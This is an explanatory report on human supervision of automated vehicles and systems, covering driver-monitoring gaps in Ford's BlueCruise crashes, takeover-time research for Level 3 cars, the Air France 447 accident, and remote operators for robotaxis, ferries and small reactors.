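Drivers can weaken these safeguards further. They can switch off emergency braking for the rest of a trip and still use BlueCruise, though neither driver had done so. They can also choose whether the car adjusts its cruising speed to the speed limits it reads, and can let it go up to 20 mph over them. In Philadelphia, the car was going 27 mph over the limit, so this feature must have been off. Even with it on, the loosest setting would have allowed 65 mph through the roadworks. At the 45 mph limit, the driver would have had almost 8 seconds to see the stopped Hyundai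 instead of about 5, although the car that swerved ahead of her shortened both times. The NTSB thought the Mach-E would also have been more likely to warn her or brake at 45 mph, since the model had done well in braking tests at up to about 50 mph.

Better automatic braking would make the outcome depend less on the driver. A US rule that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires automatic emergency braking that can avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, even at night, and that still brakes at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car going 74 mph would hit a stationary obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In a study of crash data, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76 percent at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph.

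### Do drivers behave differently?

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies comparing partial automation with manual driving, with 1,482 participants in total. They measured each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Difference under partial automation |
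|---|---|
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | 0.51 more |
| Other tasks, all studies | 0.28 more |
| Other tasks, simulators only | 0.76 more |
| Other tasks, real roads only | 0.11 more, not significant |
| Mental workload | No significant difference |

The best-supported finding is that drivers look away more. The increase did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had left out studies with weaker results. The increase in other tasks, such as texting, comes mainly from three groups of people in simulators, where crashes are harmless. Vasta and Biondi suggest that supervising bores drivers, who then look for stimulation. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that mental workload was about the same in both kinds of driving.

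Averages may also hide a change over time. In one four-week study, ten drivers handled their phones more under partial automation only in the second part of the trial. In another study, only drivers who had used partial automation before did more non-driving tasks when it was on.

Vasta and Biondi did not compare cars that monitor the driver with cars that don't, so their results show the problem that monitoring has to solve but not whether it works. Field evidence on older systems, which check for force on the steering wheel, is discouraging. A study cited by the NTSB found that drivers using such a system got a hands-off-wheel warning every 3.2 miles on average. Before a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, the car steered itself for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB considers a camera an improvement because it directly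 measures where the driver is looking.

The evidence on crashes is no better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation to similar cars with only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. The cars with partial automation did not crash less often, and the IIHS concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience. The study did not isolate the effect of driver monitoring.

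The official crash reports can't settle the matter either. US carmakers must report serious crashes in which partial automation was on. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 and Ford 35. Most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars transmit automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum. The counts therefore depend more on how companies find out about crashes than on which system is safer.

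Designers can also try to keep the driver involved without alerts. Research cited by the NTSB found that drivers stay more engaged if they can steer a little alongside the automation, although the car then stays less precisely centered in its lane. This works only in systems that require hands on the wheel, so Ford would have to give up hands-free driving to use it.

### Ratings and rules

The Mach-E's camera could not have met the tests set by Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme. For a top rating, a car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the timer. A driver could still alternate 2.9 seconds away with 2 seconds back, and keep their eyes off the road for about 36 seconds a minute, but each look back would be long enough to take in a good deal more of the road.

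The rule might not have saved the Honda's driver. The three-second limit would have brought the alerts forward by a couple of seconds, but two alerts had already failed to keep the Ford driver's attention on the road. When the second one sounded, the Honda's position had been in view for about four seconds, and he was soon looking at the screen again. A ten-second limit might have produced one more warning, though the record is too incomplete to show when.

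Euro NCAP also tests whether the camera can detect a phone held at the left or right of the upper steering wheel. The Philadelphia driver's phone seems to have been at the very top, between those two positions, so a car that passes might still miss a phone there. In the United States, the IIHS has tested driver monitoring since 2024, using a phone-shaped object and a weight on the wheel that imitates a driver's hands. Both the IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* rated BlueCruise well compared with its rivals, so a good rating did not rule out either gap that the NTSB found.

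The European Union has required systems that warn distracted drivers in new models since 2024, and in all new cars from July 2026. The United States has no equivalent requirement. In 2020, after a fatal crash in which a Tesla driver had been playing a game on his phone, the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, to develop standards for driver monitoring with SAE International and then make them compulsory. NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest, but that it could write standards without SAE. NHTSA presented early research results in November 2025 but had made no progress towards a rule by the time of the NTSB's report.

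NHTSA has also been investigating BlueCruise itself, opening a preliminary inquiry in April 2024 and raising it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. Hope (2025), in *NHTSA Expands Investigation Into Ford's BlueCruise Hands-Free Tech*, described this as essentially one step away from a recall. The analysis covers 129,222 vehicles from model years 2021 to 2024, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes*.

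In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make its driver monitoring add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and alert drivers soon enough to keep those glances short. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to tighten the speed settings. It asked NHTSA to require the same monitoring improvements from every maker of Level 2 cars, and gave both 90 days to respond. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and these concern new vehicles. Cars already on the road would change only through a recall or if Ford decided to update them.

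## How long does a person need to take back control?

Unlike a BlueCruise driver, the driver of a Level 3 car is allowed to read or watch a film, so the car has to request a takeover early enough for the driver to get ready. The time budget is the time between that request and the moment the driver must be in control.

### From the request to the first movement of the wheel

Suppose a driver is holding a phone in both hands on a motorway when the car requests a takeover, because roadworks have closed the lane ahead. The driver has to:

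1. notice the request
2. look up at the road
3. put the phone down, and move hands and feet to the controls
4. understand the scene, including what is coming up behind
5. decide whether to brake or change lane
6. turn the wheel or press the brake
7. keep the car steady afterwards, at a suitable speed.

The steps overlap, since the driver can look at the road while putting the phone away. Researchers usually stop timing at step 6, when the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way, so this "takeover time" leaves out step 7. It also makes a driver who grabs the wheel before understanding the scene look better than one who checks the mirror first.

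### What makes a takeover faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of measurements, combining 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

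Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the effects of different conditions on takeover time. The starting case is a Level 3 driver who is looking at a fixed screen, hears a warning sound and has no more than about 8 seconds before a collision, with no other traffic to consider. Each row after the first changes one condition.

| Condition changed | Estimated average takeover time |
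|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Vibration added to the sound | 1.80 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users to take into account | 2.58 s |
| No sound | 2.66 s |
| Device held in the hand | 2.71 s |
| Low urgency, such as 15 seconds or more to a collision | 3.43 s |

In the model, people holding a device need about a quarter longer to take back control. Experiments that directly compared people with and without a device found a larger average delay, 1.33 seconds, probably because many of the situations they tested were less urgent. People took over about 1.4 seconds faster after a sound or a vibration than after a light alone, though no more than five studies compared either one with a light. Age had no consistent effect.

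People also took over about a second faster on their second takeover in an experiment. Most of the 129 experiments tested each person under several conditions, so many of the recorded times come from people who had just practised. An owner whose car requests a takeover for the first time in months would probably be slower.

Later reviews agree that drivers take longer to take back control when their hands are occupied. *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance* (Shi and Bengler, 2022), which looked only at Level 3 automation, found that having to put something away lengthened the takeover by 0.63 standard deviations, about twice the effect of doing a visual task instead of a non-visual one. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), which covers 42 papers, found that tasks occupying the eyes, mind and hands caused longer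 delays than tasks occupying only the eyes and mind.

The reviews disagree on other points. Sekadakis and Yannis combined 51 studies in a meta-analysis summarised by NRSO, a road safety observatory in Athens. They found that takeovers were about 15 percent faster with a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road. They also found that takeovers were slower after urgent requests and faster in heavy traffic, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on both. Zhang and colleagues have the better evidence on urgency, because their result also holds within single experiments that varied the time available.

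Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no single takeover time applies to every situation. They listed 23 factors that affect takeover time, many of which are hard to vary separately.

### Why more time makes takeovers slower but better

In one of the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers at 60 km/h had between 3 and 15 seconds to take over.

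| Time budget | Average takeover time | Average time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Drivers given 7 seconds acted almost a second later than those given 3 seconds, but had more than four times as long left to complete the manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can act from how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their position first, while those under pressure act quickly and, in several studies, braked or steered dangerously hard. A fast takeover can therefore mean that the driver had too little time, so carmakers shouldn't treat it as a goal in itself.

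In the experiments that Liang and colleagues reviewed, the recommended time budgets for taking over range from 5 to 15 seconds. Researchers often give a distracted driver 7 seconds, but in an early study, drivers given that long still had a poor grasp of the situation. Liang and colleagues want cars to predict how long the particular driver will need and add a buffer. In the studies they tabulate, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds.

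Outcomes may improve as the time budget grows, then slowly get worse because drivers find very early requests inefficient or mistake them for false alarms. Nobody has measured this curve across a full range of budgets, and older people in one experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15. A request that comes too early usually causes some inconvenience, while one that comes too late can cause a crash, so it makes sense to err on the early side.

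### Why the average misleads

Takeover times are skewed. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a few take much longer, and the slow ones are most likely to crash. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a reasonable way to represent this. The time that only a given share of drivers exceed is:

time = median × exp(z × spread)

Here z is the number of standard deviations that cuts off that share of a bell curve, so z is 2.33 for one driver in a hundred. The table assumes a median of 2.5 seconds, a spread of 0.5 and a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h).

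| Drivers who take longer | Takeover time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2.5 s | 75 m |
| 1 in 20 | 5.7 s | 171 m |
| 1 in 100 | 8.0 s | 240 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11.7 s | 352 m |

In this example, drivers take an average of 2.8 seconds to touch the controls, and the car travels 85 metres in that time. If a carmaker allowed twice as long, about one driver in twenty would still not be touching the controls when the time ran out.

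The spread of 0.5 is an assumption. It makes the standard deviation 53 percent of the average, within the range of about 25 to 60 percent in the three experiments for which Liang and colleagues list detailed results. A spread of 0.3 would lower the one-in-a-hundred time to about 5 seconds. But the experiments understate how slow the slowest responses can be, because researchers left people who never responded out of the averages and participants were seldom asleep or drunk.

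Nearly all measured takeover times come from driving simulators, and only 5 of the 129 experiments in Zhang and colleagues' analysis used real cars. Simulators are good for showing which conditions slow people down, but less reliable for measuring how many seconds they need, since nobody can get hurt. Liang and colleagues reported an average of only 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably testers watching the road, so the figure is weak evidence of how long someone reading a message would take.

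### Arranging the car for a takeover

The simplest improvement is to keep side tasks out of the driver's hands. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning hand-held tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a fixed or head-up display instead. A built-in display can also switch the film off when the car requests a takeover, whereas a phone keeps playing. A head-up display keeps the driver's eyes on the road, but the driver may still not be paying attention to it.

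The position of the hands also affects how long a takeover takes. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms from the task to the wheel took longer than noticing the request and working out what to do, especially when the arms had far to travel. An armrest or a fixed keyboard near the wheel would shorten the movement. Shi and Bengler suggest providing a place to put down books and food quickly.

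Several concept cars have a steering wheel that retracts to make room. Retractable controls suit a car that never needs a person to drive, but they are a bad choice for a Level 3 car. If the wheel took three seconds to return, it would add more than the average takeover time to step 3, and a jammed mechanism would make the takeover impossible. A fixed wheel also lets a driver who notices a problem before the car detects it take over at once.

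### The ten-second rule

The main international rule for Level 3 cars is UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorway-type roads. It took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect two years later raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

When the car reaches the limits of what it can handle, it must request a takeover and keep driving while it waits. It must make the warning stronger within four seconds. If the driver hasn't taken over ten seconds after the request, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. If the car can foresee the event, such as the end of the motorway, it must make the request early enough to stop before it gets there. If a collision is imminent, the car must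 brake or steer without waiting for the driver. A severe fault can also justify starting the manoeuvre immediately.

At 60 km/h, a car travels about 200 metres during the ten seconds and the braking that follows. At 130 km/h it travels about 520 metres, including 360 before it starts to slow.

On the assumptions in the last table, about one driver in 360 would not have acted after ten seconds. If every driver were holding a phone, and this made every takeover a quarter longer, about one in 100 would not have acted by then. The rule doesn't depend on those drivers waking up or putting down the phone in time, because the car stops by itself if they don't. The rule also requires the car to check that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking and head movements, so drivers may not sleep.

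Few car models have been approved under the rule. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval in December 2021 and began selling its system in Germany in 2022, on the S-Class and the EQS. BMW followed with the 7 Series in 2024. Both systems at first worked only in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, where stopping distances are short and the cars behind are also moving slowly.

### Air France 447

Some handovers fail even though the person takes the controls immediately. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The accident began with faulty sensor readings, as did the Boeing 737 MAX accidents a decade later.

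Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain was on a rest break. Two co-pilots were at the controls, and the one in the right-hand seat was flying.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnect. The right-hand pilot says he has the controls and pulls the nose up. A stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
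| 2:10:16 | The left-hand pilot says they have lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is correct again. The aircraft is climbing and has lost about 50 knots. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and continues. The right-hand pilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
| About 2:11:06 | All three speed displays agree again, at 185 knots. |
| 2:11:37 | The left-hand pilot takes control. The right-hand pilot takes it back almost at once, without saying so. |
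| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

This was a fast takeover by the measure used in car experiments. The pilot took the controls as soon as the autopilot disconnected, and the fault that caused the handover had gone after about a minute. But he had begun to climb, and the aircraft lost speed until it stalled. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. BEA found that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for that fault, did not recognise that the aircraft was approaching a stall, and never diagnosed the stall.

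The alarms made the diagnosis harder. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds while the pilots were also dealing with a list of fault messages, which the left-hand pilot read out in a disorganised way. Holding the nose up then made the stall worse and the speed readings invalid, which stopped the warning. When the right-hand pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning came back.

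The captain came back just as the warning was stopping. Like the supervisor who arrived late at Three Mile Island, he had a fresh view of the situation, but by then the displays he needed were unreliable and he had less than three minutes to act.

The side-sticks probably did not help. On an A330, the two pilots' sticks are not linked, so moving one does not move the other. The computers add the two inputs together unless one pilot presses a button to take priority, and near the end both pilots were moving their sticks at once. Earlier, the left-hand pilot had noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend, but he couldn't feel his colleague's nose-up inputs. With linked controls, he would have felt them and might have objected sooner. But he could also see the climb on his instruments, and BEA's summary of the events that led to the accident does not mention the sticks.

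All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, so a lack of recent training does not fully explain what happened either. They did not recognise the fault when it came unannounced at night, in turbulence and with several alarms going off.

In 2023, a French criminal court acquitted Air France and Airbus because it could not find a certain causal link between their mistakes and the 2009 Paris-Rio crash. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros, according to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026).

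Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* gives the court's reasons. Airbus knew of 20 cases of probes icing up at high altitude, but underestimated the danger and did not inform airlines properly. Air France had not trained its pilots for a combination of failures like this one, and had given too little attention to crews' reports of similar incidents. The court held that the pilots misunderstood the fault because they lacked information about it, and that they were not to blame. Both companies said they would challenge the ruling in France's highest court.

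The ruling is consistent with the investigators' account of what the crew did. BEA does not assign blame, and its list of events includes the pilots' inappropriate control inputs. The court was deciding whether the companies' earlier failures helped put the pilots in that position. It applied the principle that a fault can establish guilt without being the only cause, although its presiding judge also called the companies "solely and entirely responsible".

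### Longer warnings, shared control and safe stops

A longer warning is possible only if the system can detect the problem early enough. A car with a good map can announce the end of a motorway minutes ahead, but it can't do the same for a tyre that has just fallen off a lorry. To give ten seconds' notice of an obstacle at 130 km/h, it would have to recognise it from 360 metres away. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and radio links between cars for this reason. The Air France crew had no warning before the autopilot disconnected, but they misunderstood the problem for the next four minutes, so it is unclear how much a few more seconds would have helped.

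Under shared control, the person and the machine steer together. The driver's hands are already on the wheel, which removes step 3. But a driver who is steering cannot also watch a film, so shared control loses the main attraction of Level 3. It can reduce the out-of-the-loop problem but not eliminate it, since the driver may still let the car do most of the steering.

After a sensor failure, an autopilot could share control by holding the last safe nose angle and thrust while the crew worked out what was wrong, instead of handing everything over at once. Pilots do much the same by hand under the procedure for unreliable airspeed. But the software would have to identify which of its remaining sensors were reliable, and it would be flying on incomplete information when its designers had least reason to rely on it.

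If the machine can stop safely by itself, the person's takeover time matters much less. This is the strongest option for a car in a traffic jam, and the UN rule requires it. Stopping is less safe on a fast motorway, because a car stopped in its lane is the kind of obstacle that the two Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia hit. Hazard lights help, and a car that can change lanes by itself may be able to reach the hard shoulder, if there is one and it is clear.

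An airliner cannot stop in flight, and a ship holding its position beside a platform may drift into it if the thrusters stop. The alternative to a handover is automation that keeps working after a fault, at least until the crew understands the situation. This costs more than an alarm because it needs sensors that don't all fail in the same way. On the Air France flight, three probes of the same kind probably iced up at about the same time.

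## What changes when the operator works from a remote control room?

An operator in a remote control room knows only what the vehicle transmits, whereas a Level 3 driver who takes back the wheel can look out of the windows and feel the car slow down. Ferry developers and robotaxi companies still want operators in control rooms because one person there can look after several vehicles.

### What distance removes and adds

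An operator on the deck of a small ferry can feel the boat drift, hear a passenger shout and turn round to look for a kayak. Cameras and microphones relay some of this to a control room ashore, but the view is usually flatter and narrower, and a screen can't reproduce the boat's motion.

An important change may be the loss of an independent view. An operator on board can check the vehicle's sensors by looking outside, but a remote operator usually looks through the vehicle's own cameras, so the same glare or fault can mislead both the software and the operator.

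Working remotely also removes the operator's personal risk. This should lower stress, but an operator who can't be hurt may have less reason to stay alert. The ship studies described below did not measure which effect is stronger.

Working remotely adds delay. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the staff who help their driverless vehicles. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by his office, puts the companies' average one-way delays at about 100 to 300 milliseconds and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car at 108 km/h covers 9 metres, while a ferry at 3 knots covers half a metre. The delay affects a remote driver twice, because the picture has to arrive before the command can go back.

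Links can also fail altogether. Several of the companies said their vehicles would then pull over or stop safely without help. That works well for one car with a bad connection, but a disaster can cut off many at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 also knocked out mobile networks.

### Driving a vehicle and advising it

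In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance, while in remote assistance the software keeps driving and the person gives it information or suggestions.

Most robotaxi companies use remote assistance. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Senator Markey that its remote staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a lorry. At Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, a car that meets an ambiguous situation sends a request to a pool of remote agents. One of them answers a question or proposes a path, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool. The software often resolves the problem before the answer arrives, and it can reject the advice.

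According to Tesla's letter, its staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort. They may take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may not exceed 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had used the tool only in training.

Delay is much less of a problem when remote operators advise a vehicle than when they drive it, but their mistakes are no less serious. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The software then sent a remote agent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the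 bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

Markey's office said this cast doubt on the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice. The doubt is justified for this kind of question, because the software has little basis for rejecting an answer it couldn't work out for itself. It can still reject a suggested path when it detects a cyclist there. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines, which Markey also criticised, doesn't explain the error. The investigators have not yet determined the cause.

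Remote staff can also help after an accident. When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### A ferry operator on board and ashore

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology built milliAmpere2, a small autonomous ferry that carries up to 12 passengers across a canal in Trondheim in about a minute. During trials in 2022, a safety operator rode on board. *Human Reliability Analysis of a safety operator on an autonomous passenger ferry* (Gargadennec, 2023) estimated what would happen if that operator moved ashore. It used SPAR-H, a method that multiplies a starting error probability by ratings of the working conditions.

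The operator's tasks are to plug in the charging cable if automatic charging fails, control how many people board, check the ferry before departure, watch the crossing, and steer with a joystick if the automation fails. Gargadennec identified nine possible errors. Two concern the cable, which nobody can plug in from a control room. These are his estimates for the other seven:

| Error | On board | Ashore | What he assumed would change ashore |
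|---|---|---|---|
| Letting too many people board | 0.17 | 0.71 | Poorer interface, less training, better procedures |
| Failing to make extra passengers leave | 0.17 | 0.71 | The same |
| Missing an error message | 0.55 | 0.03 | More time, less stress, better screens |
| Leaving with too little battery | 0.002 | 0.0005 | Less stress, better screens |
| Managing speed badly | 0.23 | 0.43 | Harder task |
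| Losing track of what is around the ferry | 0.29 | 0.60 | More stress, less training, better screens |
| Steering badly | 0.29 | 0.55 | Less training |

A manual takeover requires the operator to manage speed, lookout and steering together. If errors in these three tasks were independent, the chance of at least one would be 61 percent on board and 90 percent ashore. Both figures are hard to believe for a slow boat on a one-minute crossing.

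They are also guesses, as Gargadennec acknowledged, because the control room did not exist yet. The large improvement in noticing error messages comes entirely from assuming that the room would be calm and well equipped. He also used SPAR-H's multiplier of 3 for low training throughout, although the method gives 10 for diagnosis. Using 10 would raise the chance of missing a message ashore from 0.03 to 0.1.

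The more useful result is the list of tasks that are harder from a distance. An operator ashore can't stand in front of a gate or judge speed by looking at the quay. Gargadennec recommended more steering practice and a system to control passenger numbers. He left out emergencies because Tørressen had analysed them in 2021 for an operator on board and had concluded that the operator should do little except help passengers.

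### Testing the same ferry in a simulator

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 32 people supervised a virtual version of the ferry milliAmpere2 from a control room. Half were licensed navigators and half regularly played video games. The ferry stopped by itself for one boat, which left it in the path of another. The operator had to notice this, switch to manual control and steer clear.

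The researchers varied five factors: the operator's experience, the wait before the hazard (5 or 30 minutes), the number of ferries (one in light traffic or three in heavy traffic), the time available (20 or 60 seconds), and whether a warning appeared. With 60 seconds, everyone took over before a collision. With 20 seconds, the share who did so depended on the other conditions:

| | With a warning | Without a warning |
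|---|---|---|
| One ferry | 100% | 75% |
| Three ferries | 75% | 0% |

Cheng and colleagues combined these results with a method called Human-System Interaction in Autonomy, which sets out the person's tasks beside the machine's to find where either could fail. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each factor to the outcomes it affects and gives each outcome a table of probabilities. They drew a link wherever a statistical test found a significant effect and filled most of the tables from the experiment. An analyst can set one condition, such as the number of ferries, and find the chance of failure. It is 31 percent for three ferries, averaged over both time limits and both warning conditions, and 6 percent for one ferry.

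To count as adequate, a takeover had to happen in time and while the ferry was further from each boat than their combined length, about 15 metres. Only 69 percent of takeovers were adequate when operators had 60 seconds, and 20 percent when they had 20 seconds.

Experience had no significant effect on any measure. This is weak evidence that navigators and gamers are equally good, because with groups of 16 the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. Stopping a slow ferry in a narrow canal with a joystick also takes little seamanship, and a navigator might do much better than a gamer in a storm or a crowded shipping lane.

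The effect of waiting is also doubtful. The researchers suggest that a long, boring wait weakens awareness, but in their own figures, people who had waited 30 minutes kept a good distance from both boats more often than those who had waited five.

Each of the eight combinations of time, traffic and warning was probably tested on about four people, so even if none of the four took over in time, the true success rate could be as high as about 50 percent. The researchers also made sure that everyone could see and hear the warning, so the experiment can't show how often a distracted operator would miss it.

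### How many vehicles can one person run?

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who study how people work with robots, proposed a simple formula in 2003:

number of machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to help it. If a vehicle runs for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one person can supervise 9 / 1 + 1 = 10 vehicles.

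The formula overestimates how many vehicles one operator can handle because it assumes that each vehicle calls just as the operator finishes with the previous one. Suppose each vehicle calls once an hour for 1.5 minutes and runs alone for the other 58.5 minutes. The formula then allows 40 vehicles, which would keep the operator busy for the whole hour. Real calls come at irregular times, so they pile up.

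With 30 vehicles, the operator is busy for 45 minutes of every hour, or 75 percent of the time. In the simplest queue model, calls arrive at random and vary in length, and one operator takes them in order:

mean wait = call length × busy share / (1 − busy share)

This gives 1.5 × 0.75 / 0.25 = 4.5 minutes.

| Vehicles | Operator busy | Mean wait | Calls that wait more than 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
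| 10 | 25% | 0.5 min | 2% |
| 20 | 50% | 1.5 min | 9% |
| 30 | 75% | 4.5 min | 33% |
| 36 | 90% | 13.5 min | 64% |
| 40 | 100% | Grows without limit | |

The length of a call must include the time the operator needs to understand the situation. If 30 vehicles each call once an hour and each call takes 90 seconds, the operator is busy 75 percent of the time. Adding 30 seconds to each call raises that to 100 percent. In a 2008 simulation of drone operators, Cummings and Mitchell found that allowing for such delays cut the predicted number of drones one person could control by up to 67 percent. Loss of situation awareness caused most of the delay.

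If ten operators share the calls from all 300 of their vehicles, instead of each handling 30 vehicles, the mean wait in the same model falls from 4.5 minutes to about 11 seconds. However, the operator who answers usually knows nothing about the vehicle.

### When every vehicle calls at once

The queue model assumes that vehicles run into trouble independently. The San Francisco power cut broke that assumption by turning off traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request an agent's confirmation that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests produced a backlog.

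Waymo (2026) told California's regulators that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55.

Staff or emergency workers had to move at least 63 Waymo cars by hand, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The company's cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times and in one case waited 53 minutes.

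The ten operators in the example above would do no better. Suppose a blackout makes each of the 300 cars call after only 20 minutes of driving. The operators can handle 400 calls an hour, which is enough to keep only 133 cars moving. The other 167 would be standing still, most of them for more than 20 minutes at a time.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure". He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to tell its cars that a district has lost power. The second change goes further because it reduces the number of requests instead of speeding up the response to them.

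### Ratios in practice

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). The number of cars in service per agent was lower, since some cars are always parked or charging. Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for every hour an agent was on duty. Agents could therefore spend an average of at most about 1.8 minutes per ride, even if they were always busy.

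Chinese companies publish their own ratios of vehicles to operators. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), which relies on a newsletter's account of earnings calls, puts WeRide at 40 vehicles per operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and Pony.ai at 20. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide has one operator for every three vehicles. Chinese regulators long required about the same ratio in China but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress (2026).

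A higher ratio of vehicles to remote operators may mean better software, longer waits or an easier city. An outsider can't tell which without knowing how often the vehicles request help, and none of the seven companies gave Markey that figure. The companies say it is a trade secret. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, suggested they withhold it because it would show how far the vehicles are from true autonomy.

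The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. For ships, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, scheduled a voluntary code on autonomous ships for adoption in May 2026 and a mandatory one to take effect in 2032. The drafters agreed that every ship needs a human master, on board or ashore, who has the means to intervene. The code sets goals for remote operations but does not limit the number of ships per person.

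### One crew for several reactors

Nuclear engineers face the same question with small reactors built in groups, where the crew works on site but supervises several reactors. US rules normally require at least four licensed operators on shift for one operating reactor. In 2021 the NRC accepted a plan from the company NuScale for three operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room.

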